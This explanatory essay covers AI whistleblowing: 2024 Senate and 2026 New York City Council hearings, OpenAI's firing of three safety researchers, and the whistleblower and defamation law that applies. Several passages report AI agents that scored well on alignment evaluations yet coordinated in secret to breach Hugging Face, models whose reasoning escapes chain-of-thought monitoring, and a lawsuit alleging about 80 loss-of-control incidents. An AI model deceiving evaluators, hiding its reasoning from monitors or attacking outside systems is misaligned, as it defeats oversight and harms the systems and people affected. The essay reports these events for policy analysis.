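William Saunders, who signed the June 2024 "right to warn" letter, had spent three years at OpenAI researching how people could control advanced AI. *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024) contains the accusation that is easiest to check in the two OpenAI insiders' statements. He wrote that, for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass its access controls and steal its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. He also accused the company of repeatedly putting deployment ahead of rigorous testing. He asked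 for a clear point of contact for insiders, legal protection for those who spoke up, third-party testing of models before and after release, and an independent body to oversee the industry.

David Evan Harris worked on election interference and responsible AI at Facebook and Meta from 2018 to 2023. His main claim was that companies called for regulation in public while their lobbyists arrived with "the goal of killing or hobbling every piece of legislation related to AI", as quoted in *Former OpenAI, Meta, Google officials urge Congress to adopt AI safety*. He wanted a single federal law, which he argued would also help the companies by sparing them from having to comply with fifty different state laws.

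Margaret Mitchell, a former Google researcher who was by then chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, testified in a personal capacity. She had helped invent model cards, short documents in which developers state what a model is for, how they tested it and where it performs badly. Many companies publish these voluntarily. Toner wanted the law to require something similar but more extensive.

Witnesses leave things out when they speak, so their written statements are worth reading too. Toner wrote that her time on OpenAI's board had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". She left this out of her opening remarks, although her experience on the board set her apart from other policy experts. Saunders attached the whole June 2024 letter to his statement. Blumenthal then put the witnesses' full written testimony in the official record, so there will be a permanent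 copy of the letter even if its organisers take down the web page.

Some of what Saunders told the senators was already public. OpenAI had reported days earlier that its new model, o1, could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. His claim that OpenAI's security was weak was more valuable, because he had worked behind the company's access controls and risked prosecution for lying.

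Saunders overstated another point under oath when he said that o1 had gone from failing to qualify for an international programming contest to winning a gold medal. According to OpenAI, a version of the model trained for the contest ranked around the middle of the human contestants under the competition's rules. It reached a gold-medal score only when OpenAI let it submit 10,000 answers per problem instead of 50. OpenAI had announced the model only five days before the hearing, and Saunders may have seen the headline result without the conditions.

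### Which requests reached a bill

Most of the witnesses' requests later appeared in some bill, but most had also appeared somewhere before the hearing.

| Request | Who made it | Where it appeared later | Where it had appeared before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency about risks and testing | Toner, Saunders | California's SB 53, enacted in 2025 | Blumenthal and Hawley's framework |
| Independent audits or tests | Toner, Saunders | The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from 2026 | SB 1047 |
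| Whistleblower protection | Toner, Saunders | SB 53, and a federal bill from 2025 | SB 1047 and the June 2024 letter |
| Clearer liability | Toner | The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill from 2025 | Blumenthal and Hawley's framework |
| Government oversight | Saunders | Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill for a federal testing programme | Their own framework |
| One national set of rules | Harris | The Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft, which stalled in 2026 | Blumenthal and Hawley's framework, in part |

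Blumenthal and Hawley had drafted their framework a year earlier. It included licences for high-risk AI development, an independent oversight body, and liability for companies whose products cause harm. Saunders and Harris praised it in their testimony. Blumenthal asked the witnesses for ways to strengthen it, but he wanted votes at least as much as ideas, and said he hoped the hearing would give his colleagues the urgency he felt.

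Much of the federal legislation in the table came from senators who had taken part in the hearing. The Whistleblowers Blog's *Need for Whistleblower Protections in Artificial Intelligence Industry* reports that Dick Durbin questioned the witnesses. A year later, he and Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which was meant to let people sue over harm from AI systems much as they can over other defective products. The testimony may have helped the senators settle details, but Hawley, at least, already wanted liability rules. None of these federal bills is known to have become law. California's SB 53 did become law, but it owes more to the state's earlier failed bill and the experts Governor Newsom convened afterwards than to the Senate testimony.

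On the five-grade scale, the hearing gets a small share of the credit for "a bill introduced". The results of Toner's requests for research money and government experts are harder to trace, because Congress can pay for both through ordinary budgets without passing an AI bill.

### New York, 5 October 2026

The New York hearing was much larger. Julie Menin, the council's speaker, held it as a Committee of the Whole, a hearing of all 51 members. The council had not held one since 2022. Dugan reported in the Wall Street Journal that the schedule had 14 panels with dozens of speakers. The session lasted nearly ten hours.

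Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta agreed to testify only after Menin threatened them with subpoenas, according to Key4biz's *New York chiama a testimoniare Anthropic, OpenAI, Google e Meta*. On 28 September the New York City Council announced that all four would testify in public under oath. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, which combines his rocket company with xAI, stayed away even after it received a subpoena. It instead sent a letter saying it wanted to work with the city, according to CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing*.

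Coxon testified voluntarily and in person. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, testified remotely under subpoena. *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) describes all three men's testimony in detail.

Coxon told the council that humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI on the current path, and that this could end in extinction. He had said much the same in September. He added that AI now writes most of the code inside the companies and that "people do not check it that carefully anymore". He described his own last work at Anthropic as trying to automate himself. The claim about code is more useful to a legislator than the forecast, because an auditor could check how many changes a company's engineers review and how long they spend on each.

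Kokotajlo argued that companies may not notice when their safety work has failed. He said that developers train AI systems without really designing them, which makes the field more like psychology than engineering. His example was OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July. He said the agents had "reasonable-looking scores on their alignment evaluations", which test whether they behave as intended, yet they coordinated in secret and OpenAI took days to find out. OpenAI's own report supports him on the delay, since it dates the attack to 11–13 July and the discovery that its agents were probably responsible to 20 July. But he had left OpenAI two years before the incident, so he was interpreting published reports, as any outside expert could have done.

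Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three", but most of his testimony was about a contract. He said he had tried to stop Google from signing a Pentagon deal with "no restrictions against killer robots or mass spying". He sent Demis Hassabis, then the head of Google DeepMind, 25 pages of contract language and oversight measures. Hassabis passed them to two senior policy executives, and Google signed before they had finished their evaluation. Turner left in June. *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (Stan, 2026) notes that he had already told this story in an essay in July. But Google had staff at the hearing, so councillors could ask them about it directly.

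### Making a company answer

Menin asked each company to quantify the worst-case risk from AI. Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations, said she didn't know, and that it didn't matter whether the chance of catastrophe was 1, 10 or 20 per cent, because none of these was "remotely acceptable". Menin called the answer "flippant at best", according to an AP report carried by Boston 25 News. Dwyer replied that what mattered was the commitment to safety.

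Dwyer was right that any figure would have been a guess. Toner had told the Senate in 2024 that no accepted method existed for measuring the risks, and Coxon and Turner were offering judgements rather than measurements. But the rest of her answer creates a difficulty for OpenAI, because a company that considers a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe unacceptable, and doesn't know the chance, needs another reason to think that its next model is safe enough to train. Dwyer herself said that companies should not train models unless they can make "an extremely strong case" for keeping them under human control. The best follow-up would have been to ask for OpenAI's written case for the model it was training at the time.

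Menin also raised a remark by Altman, published the day before, that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in exchange for AI's benefits. Dwyer answered that some risks were clearly unacceptable, but that OpenAI thought it was important to get the technology to as many people as possible. When asked about OpenAI's firing of researchers accused of sharing information about rogue agents, she said she had not been involved in the decision and didn't know whether that was why they were fired.

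Her last answer shows a weakness in using hearings this way. A legislature can make a company send a witness, but if the company chooses the witness, it can send someone who honestly doesn't know the answer, and an oath does little to help with that. It would be more useful to send questions in advance, or to subpoena documents or the manager who made the decision.

SpaceXAI gave way within eleven days, after the council formally warned that it would go to the state's Supreme Court, New York's main trial court. The company sent its director of global government affairs, Gabriela Castillo Madrid, to testify by video on 16 October. EFE's *Nueva York considera «inaceptables» las explicaciones de SpaceX* reports that she said the company was focused on safety. Devin Kim, one of its earliest AI employees, told the same committee that the company had considered "tasteful nudes" acceptable. Castillo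 Madrid avoided commenting on Kim's dismissal.

Menin then said she had seen Grok, the company's AI tool, generate sexualised images with her face within seconds and offer options to make them more sexualised. She said the company's testimony was not credible. Her demonstration is better evidence than her opinion of the testimony, because other people could repeat the demonstration. It also helped that Kim spoke to the same committee as Castillo Madrid, so councillors did not have to rely on a company's description of itself.

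Companies sometimes concede a point under questioning. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary hearing in October 2026 that the company's response to a breach was "not good enough". His admission is more believable than the same criticism from an opponent because it went against his employer's interest. Critics can quote it if OpenAI later describes its response as adequate. But by itself it counts only as a reply, because admitting a failure doesn't commit a company to any particular remedy.

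The engineer who remembers a skipped safety test has a claim that suits a hearing where the company also appears. A councillor could ask the company's witness under oath whether it ran the test before release. A "no" would confirm her account, and lying under oath would be dangerous. If the witness didn't know, the councillor could require a written answer.

### The ten bills

The council was considering ten bills on AI. News reports describe proposals that would:

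- require independent validation of AI systems, with a fine of $25,000 for each case in which a company deployed one without it
- require companies to disclose information about their AI tools
- give whistleblowers a share of the fines paid by companies that break the law
- let New Yorkers sue if an AI agent harms them
- ensure that a human can shut down an AI model
- protect the privacy of what people tell chatbots
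- ban AI depictions of public officials without their permission.

Expansión's *Elon Musk al estrado* (2026) reports the fine. It looks small compared with the cost of training a leading model, but the total could grow if the city counted each deployment separately. A share of the fines may matter more to employees, who otherwise take the risk of reporting a company with no prospect of compensation. Accounts of the shutdown proposal differ. Dugan described a "kill switch" run by the city, while CBS News' *Elon Musk's SpaceX to testify at NYC Council meeting on AI safety* mentioned only that a human must be able to shut a model down. A city official with the power to shut down a model would face very different decisions from an engineer at the company.

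The testimony did not prompt these bills, which *New York City writes bill to rein in AI* (Gioino, 2026) had reported on 25 September, ten days before the hearing. Witnesses could still affect the amendments and the vote, but no vote on any of the ten bills is known as of early December 2026.

The council passed other bills during the delay. In November it voted 44 to 5 for Menin's ban on using personal data to charge customers different prices, according to Common Dreams' *New York City Fights 'Predatory Corporate Tactics' With Ban on Surveillance Pricing*. In early December it passed six bills on e-bike safety. So the delay does not mean that the council was unwilling to regulate technology companies.

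An earlier AI bill, Intro 926, gives a better idea of the pace. Menin presented the bill, which set standards for city agencies' use of AI, at a hearing on 28 October 2024. Thirteen months later, the New York City Council (2025) announced a package of AI legislation that included it. At that speed, the ten bills of 2026 would not be ready until November 2027. The new bills are also more ambitious, because Intro 926 covered only city agencies, which, unlike companies, cannot threaten to withdraw their products from New York. A city also has limited powers, and Congress could override its rules, as the Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft would have done to state AI laws.

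### Who gets invited, and what they contribute

*How Are Politicians Informed?*, by Ban, Park and You, is the largest study of congressional witnesses. It covers 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 committee hearings between 1960 and 2018, or about ten per hearing. Ban, Park and You compared the kinds of people who testified across committees and periods, and examined how much analytical information each kind provided. They found that partisan considerations influence how much a committee turns to outsiders for information, and which outsiders it asks. Mclaren's summary for the American Political Science Association, *Who Do Members of Congress Receive Information from When Making Policies?*, singles out partisan incentives as the most important of several influences.

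Members of Congress are rarely experts in the subjects they legislate on, so they need outside information, and whoever controls that information has some control over policy. In their book *Hearings on the Hill*, the same political scientists, Ban, Park and You, argue that close competition between the parties gives party leaders and interest groups opportunities to influence policy this way.

The figures are good evidence about who testifies, because they cover so many hearings over almost six decades, but much weaker evidence that testimony changes laws. A committee that already intends to pass a bill may invite more expert witnesses, so expert testimony could be correlated with a bill's passage even if it influenced no senator. The study covers only Congress, and city councils may choose witnesses differently.

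The way committees choose witnesses also affects how much readers can learn from a panel's agreement. If only 20 of 100 former AI employees wanted a new law, a committee that picked four at random would get four supporters about once in 800 tries. A chair who wants the law can pick four supporters every time, so their agreement reflects what the chair wanted and is little evidence of what former employees in general think.

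A Democrat and a Republican convened the 2024 panel together, so party rivalry does not explain it. But both wanted to regulate AI, and they invited no one to argue against regulation. Hawley reasonably defended this at the hearing by saying that the subcommittee had already heard from many AI executives, who always seemed to have a large financial interest in their rosy predictions.

### Whether hearings are staged

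Sceptics say hearings are theatre, and both cases provide plenty of evidence for this. The legislators had prepared their proposals before they heard the witnesses, and Coxon and Turner had already published their main points. The question about the probability of catastrophe was good for headlines, but an answer of 5 per cent would have done little to help the council decide what to put in a bill.

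Defenders reply that a hearing creates a record on which later laws can rely. Intro 926 is the closest example. According to citymeetings.nyc's *Council Member Julie Menin discusses AI governance and introduces Intro 926* (2024), Menin cited an audit that had found gaps in how city agencies governed their use of AI, and described a tool that the education department had failed to report. A year later, the bill was part of the council's package. But her evidence came from auditors, and the hearing mainly gave her a chance to present it.

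The 2024 Senate hearing has had no such clear result. California's legislative staff used open letters to quote insiders on the dangers of AI, but they were writing three months before Saunders and Toner testified. Staff drafting a bill now could quote Saunders on the weaknesses that would have let engineers steal GPT-4, and point out that he described them under oath. His testimony would carry more weight than a letter if companies challenged the law in court, where judges sometimes ask what evidence the legislature had.

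Questioning the companies is a better reason to hold a hearing than giving a platform to critics, who could have reached the public without one, though both sides of this argument tend to concentrate on the critics. Dwyer might never have volunteered OpenAI's standard for training a model, and SpaceXAI refused to appear until the council threatened to take it to court. Even a hearing staged for publicity can get answers that a reporter could not, if the legislators spend their time on questions a company would prefer to avoid.

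## What critics risk: the 2026 firings at OpenAI and the law

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, the researchers whose firing came up at the New York hearing, all worked on AI safety at OpenAI. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate how the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI says it fired the three for breaking its rules on sensitive information, but they say they never shared anything confidential outside the company. Even if they are right, the law may not have protected them, because protection under American whistleblower laws depends heavily on whom an employee tells.

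### The firings

The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal investigation, which the Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. It begins with a leak to The Information, a technology news site, which reported on 1 September 2026 that OpenAI's model Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Many current models write out their reasoning step by step, and researchers read this "chain of thought" to catch misbehaviour. Balesni had been trying to get AI companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't read.

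While looking for the source of the leak, OpenAI's security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research. Greenblatt had drafted a proposal much like Balesni's, and METR had hired him to help analyse the Hugging Face logs. The security staff found that some of the three had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at 2 pm and fired them.

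Reports differ on the date of the firings. The Journal's investigation puts the phone checks in September but doesn't say which day the researchers were fired. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives 1 October, while Emarat Al Youm's *إقالة باحثين في "أوبن إيه آي" بعد اكتشاف محادثات سرية* (2026) gives September. The Journal broke the news on Thursday 1 October, according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*, and the researchers wrote the following week that the firings had happened "last week". OpenAI therefore fired them between 28 September and 1 October.

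Each of the three described a different reason.

| Researcher | The reason they say OpenAI gave | Their reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | He was OpenAI's technical contact with METR, so talking to it was his job |
| Balesni | He talked too much to outside safety organisations | He had permission to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt, and removed company secrets before sharing it |
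| Wang | She repeatedly opened an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and ignored her request to remove it; she opened one sensitive message by accident and reported it |

Korbak said nobody had told him which messages were at fault or put anything in writing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was that he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' thinking. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied being the source for The Information's article and argued that it had damaged their work on an agreement between companies. Greenblatt also denied leaking to the site.

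OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October in a statement reproduced in the Financial Express article *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They wrote that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", but they did not say what the breach was. A spokeswoman later told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings. She said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the email account itself, which makes the reason Wang reports harder to understand.

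The best argument for OpenAI is that it had tolerated public dissent until then. Three weeks before the firings, Balesni wrote on X that AI was more than 10 per cent likely to kill everyone. Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and "very happy" that he was allowed to say so (The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*). The three researchers counted 394 OpenAI employees among the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier", and there is no sign that the company dismissed anyone for signing. But a company that wanted to discourage dissent might only need to fire three prominent employees.

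The disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak, since many innocent people may use the setting. Korbak called it a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. But it may also leave the researchers unable to show what they wrote. OpenAI could help settle the matter by telling the three, in writing, which information it thinks they mishandled. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Balesni publicly invited it to do so.

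OpenAI also fired two researchers for alleged leaks in April 2024, according to Woo and Palazzolo of The Information. One was Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had shared a memo about the company's security with its board. He said the alleged leak was a harmless brainstorming document that he had sent to three outside researchers. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi pointed out that Aschenbrenner was at least told which action he was fired for.

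The three also worried that OpenAI would use their firing as an excuse to stop working with METR, but on 16 November it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed this but thought it fell short of Sam Altman's September promise to give assessors the same access as employees. Apollo Research, another of the four, can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. An employee who confides in an assessor therefore can't be sure that the public will hear about it.

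### Twenty House Democrats write to OpenAI

Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, promised to demand answers on the day the story broke. His letter, dated 29 October and signed by twenty House Democrats, contained 11 sets of questions and a deadline of 13 November. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, the lawmakers asked:

- what the three had shared, with whom, and why this was a reason to fire them
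- whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies
- whether Altman would promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information
- whether OpenAI would keep its pause on its most capable models until independent oversight was in place.

They also raised a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring months before the Hugging Face breach. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time.

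There is no public record that OpenAI replied by the deadline or by early December 2026, though it may have answered privately. In an earlier letter, Rep. Greg Casar had asked the company 23 questions, due by 24 August, and it answered a week late. In his September response, *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), he noted that OpenAI had pointed him to its blog post, a conference presentation and reports that were already public. He complained that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had been as open as he had asked.

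OpenAI risked little by disappointing Casar because his party was in the minority. The Democrats wanted the chief executives to testify under oath, but only the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, could make that happen (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*). Because of the November elections, Democrats will chair the House committees from January 2027. Those committees can issue subpoenas, so they might compel OpenAI to answer Casar's unanswered questions.

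### California's SB 53

Employees in California generally work "at will" under section 2922 of the state's Labor Code, so an employer can dismiss them at any time without giving a reason. Whistleblower laws are exceptions, and the most important one for AI companies is SB 53, whose employment rules took effect on 1 January 2026 as sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the Labor Code.

The law protects a "covered employee", defined as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An alignment researcher probably qualifies, but an accountant who happens to see an alarming document probably doesn't. The definition does not mention contractors or former employees.

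SB 53 protects an employee's report only if she has reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken SB 53. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. She is still protected if she was mistaken, as long as her belief was reasonable.

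A covered employee may report a problem to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct it. The list does not include reporters, forum readers or outside safety researchers. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel.

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so a company that skips a test it promised in the framework breaks state law. This also helps employees outside the safety team, because an older law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to a government agency or testifies about it to a public body.

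An employee who sues under SB 53 must first show that her protected report was a contributing factor in her dismissal. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate reasons. OpenAI therefore has a legal motive, as well as a public-relations one, to say that safety concerns had nothing to do with the firings.

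Korbak, Balesni and Wang would struggle to base a claim on their conversations with Greenblatt or METR, since neither is a protected recipient. They would have a stronger claim based on what they told people inside OpenAI. Balesni discussed his proposal with a board member and a senior executive, and Korbak spent months raising concerns about monitoring. A court would still have to decide whether those warnings described a specific and substantial danger or only a worrying trend in how models are built. There is no public record of a lawsuit by any of the three.

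Congress could weaken these protections. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, writes that a draft federal bill circulated by Anthropic would stop states from requiring AI companies to publish safety plans. Employees in California could then still report a catastrophic danger, but state law might no longer require their companies to follow a safety plan, which would leave employees with no breach of that duty to report.

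### Federal law and the complaint about OpenAI

No federal law specifically protects AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792) in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. The bill would protect employees and contractors who report a breach of federal law, a security weakness that could let someone steal AI technology, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to the public. They could report to a regulator, to Congress or inside the company, and no employment contract could take away their right to do so.

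The Senate bill went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions. Congress is not known to have passed it or its House counterpart by early December 2026. If the bills have not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, they will expire and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

Securities law already offers some protection. The Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to "impede" a person from contacting SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined one, the energy company Monolith Resources, $225,000 because its separation agreements made employees give up their right to a whistleblower award.

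In July 2024 anonymous whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI under this rule. Their complaint covered employment and severance agreements as well as the non-disparagement terms that OpenAI had just dropped. They alleged that the agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to waive whistleblower awards. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures.

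On 1 August Grassley (2024) asked OpenAI for copies of its revised agreements, how many employees had asked permission to speak to federal authorities since 2023, and how many SEC investigations the company had faced. The deadline was 15 August (Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff*, 2024). Stephen Kohn, the whistleblowers' lawyer, thought questions from senators were "not sufficient" to undo the deterrent effect of the agreements (Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*). The SEC is not known to have penalised OpenAI over the complaint.

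The SEC route suits only some criticisms. Skipping a safety test isn't in itself a securities violation, but it could be part of one if the company told investors it had run the test. The order of reporting also matters. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the US Supreme Court held that the anti-retaliation provision of the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act protects only people who have reported to the SEC. An employee who is fired for complaining to her manager before she has reported to the SEC can't rely on that provision.

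### When European law protects going public

The European Union's whistleblower directive, Directive 2019/1937, is more generous. It covers former workers and contractors, and Article 15 can protect someone who tells the press or posts online. She must have reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true, and one of these conditions must normally apply:

- She reported to the authorities, with or without reporting internally first, and nobody took appropriate action in time, which usually means three months.
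- She has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because the damage could be irreversible.
- She has reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to the authorities would bring retaliation or achieve little, for example because someone might destroy the evidence.

Article 21 of the EU's Whistleblower Directive shields a whistleblower who meets the directive's conditions from liability for defamation or breach of confidentiality, provided she reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. The directive covers breaches of EU law in certain fields, and Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extends it to breaches of that Act. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, so skipping a test might count as a breach.

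"Imminent or manifest danger" leaves a lot of room for argument. If a company has released a model without testing whether it can help someone make a biological weapon, an employee has a reasonable case for going public at once. An employee with only a general belief that the industry is moving too fast would find it much harder to use the directive, because she has to identify a breach. Each member state has its own version of the rules, so an employee in Dublin or Paris needs advice from a local lawyer before she relies on them.

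### Defamation suits and privilege

A company that can't fire a critic might sue her for defamation, which requires a false statement of fact that harms its reputation. In American courts, a well-known company would usually also have to prove actual malice, meaning that she knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. California lets defendants ask a judge to dismiss weak suits over public issues early and order the company to pay their legal fees. An honest critic would probably win, but she could still spend months worrying about the case.

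A critic has much stronger protection when she speaks in a court or a legislature. Section 47(b) of California's Civil Code makes statements in judicial, legislative and other official proceedings privileged, so she can't be liable for defamation even if the company proves that a statement was false. In *Silberg v. Anderson* (1990), the California Supreme Court held that the court privilege covers statements by participants that are connected to the case and serve its purposes. The privilege exists because witnesses would hold back if the losing side could sue them. Prosecutors can still charge witnesses with perjury. Other states set different limits on the privilege.

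The privilege doesn't automatically cover the same accusation when a witness repeats it on X. But section 47(d) protects a fair and true press report of an official proceeding, including what the witness tells the reporter about the proceeding. A critic who testifies first and then gives a newspaper the transcript is therefore safer than one who goes to the newspaper first.

Privilege against defamation claims does not allow her to reveal trade secrets. A separate federal law, 18 U.S.C. section 1833(b), gives immunity to anyone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected breach of the law. The immunity also covers disclosure in a document filed in court under seal, but not in a post on LessWrong.

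### One disclosure in five venues

In this example, the engineer who remembers a skipped safety test works, or worked, in California for a large AI developer. Her job was to assess the risk of critical incidents, and the company had promised the test in its published framework. Each time, she says, "The company released the model without running this test."

| Whom she tells | If she still works there | If she has left | Defamation |
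|---|---|---|---|
| The attorney general, privately | SB 53 and section 1102.5 forbid retaliation | She has no job to lose, but it is unclear whether SB 53 covers her | Generally privileged |
| A reporter | The company can probably fire her | The company may sue her under her confidentiality agreement | No privilege; truth is a defence |
| A forum | The company can probably fire her | The same risk of a lawsuit | No privilege; truth is a defence |
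| A court, as a witness | Firing her for truthful testimony is probably illegal | She can testify, though the judge may seal confidential details | Privileged |
| A legislative committee in California | Section 1102.5 protects testimony about a suspected breach of the law | She has no job to lose; a subpoena helps if she signed a confidentiality agreement | Privileged |

The current employee's position changes the most from row to row. Her statement could be equally true and useful to the public in every row, but California protects her job when she makes it to the attorney general and probably doesn't when she makes it to a newspaper. If she goes to the attorney general first and then to a reporter, the company may argue that it fired her for talking to the reporter. Going to the attorney general first still helps, because it creates dated evidence of a protected report, and a jury might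 doubt that the newspaper was the company's only reason for firing her.

California has protected employees who testify truthfully since at least 1959, when a state appeal court decided *Petermann v. International Brotherhood of Teamsters*. A union employee said that his employer had told him to lie to a committee of the state Assembly and had fired him the day after he told the truth. The court ruled that he could sue, because employers can't be free to fire people for refusing to commit perjury.

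One advantage of talking to a reporter rather than posting on a forum is that California's shield law stops state courts from jailing or fining reporters for contempt if they refuse to name a source. A company that sues an anonymous forum user can ask the court to make the site reveal what it knows about her. Judges often want to see evidence of a real claim first, but her anonymity would still depend on a lawyer and a site she doesn't control. If a reporter's source is a current employee, the shield law doesn't stop her employer from searching its own systems or asking to see her phone.

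The state where a critic works can matter as much as the venue she chooses. New York's Labor Law section 740 covers former employees and independent contractors, and it protects disclosures to Congress, a state legislature or an elected local body. It could therefore protect an engineer in Manhattan who told a City Council member about a substantial and specific danger to public safety, even if it broke no law. The council's proposal to share fines with whistleblowers would add a financial reward to this protection.

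In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging about 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. His office is now a more promising place for OpenAI's engineers to report concerns, because it has its own reasons to hear from them. It can also call them as witnesses if the case goes to trial. The office may respond more slowly to an employee of another company.

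A protected disclosure is still risky. A lawsuit can take years, and even winning doesn't restore an employee's career at a company where her colleagues no longer trust her. If she loses her job, she also loses her unvested shares. Korbak said colleagues at OpenAI had told him they were now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise safety concerns, a fear that a company can cause without breaking any law.

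### Subpoenas to outside critics

Critics who never worked for an AI company can still face legal demands from one. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, NBC News reported that October. They included Encode, the Midas Project, the San Francisco Foundation and the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI issued the subpoenas in Elon Musk's lawsuit against it, though none of the groups was a party to the case.

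Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said that a sheriff's deputy served him at home while he was having dinner with his wife. OpenAI wanted his private messages about the company's restructuring and about SB 53, a California bill that Encode was supporting. He accused the company of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, said that he would happily have told OpenAI he had no money from Musk, but that it had in effect asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public with whom his group had discussed the restructuring.

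Jason Kwon, responding for OpenAI, said Encode had joined the dispute by filing its brief. He said OpenAI wanted to know who funded the groups and whether Musk was behind their campaigns, and that subpoenas were a normal part of a lawsuit. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly disagreed. "At what is possibly a risk to my whole career," he wrote, "this doesn't seem great."

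Kwon had a point about funding. OpenAI was accusing Musk of harassing it, so whether he had funded the groups was relevant, and one of them, the Future of Life Institute, had received $10 million from him in 2015. But Encode's messages to legislators about SB 53 had no obvious connection to that accusation, and the Midas Project had not filed a brief in the case. OpenAI could have asked all seven groups only about Musk's funding.

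Lawyers in a federal case can issue subpoenas without asking a judge first. Under Rule 45 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the recipient can object in writing, usually within 14 days, and the other side must then ask a court to enforce the subpoena. The rule also requires lawyers to avoid imposing an undue burden. These protections are a good defence for a group that can afford a lawyer, but a nonprofit with two or three employees may have to stop its other work to deal with the subpoena.

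Subpoenas to outside groups can also expose insiders. If the Midas Project had handed over everything Johnston described, OpenAI might have learned which of its former employees had been talking to critics. A company's lawyers may one day ask for any message the engineer sends to a campaign group. She could ask the group for the name of a lawyer who represents whistleblowers and tell that lawyer about the test instead, since lawyers must normally keep what their clients tell them confidential.
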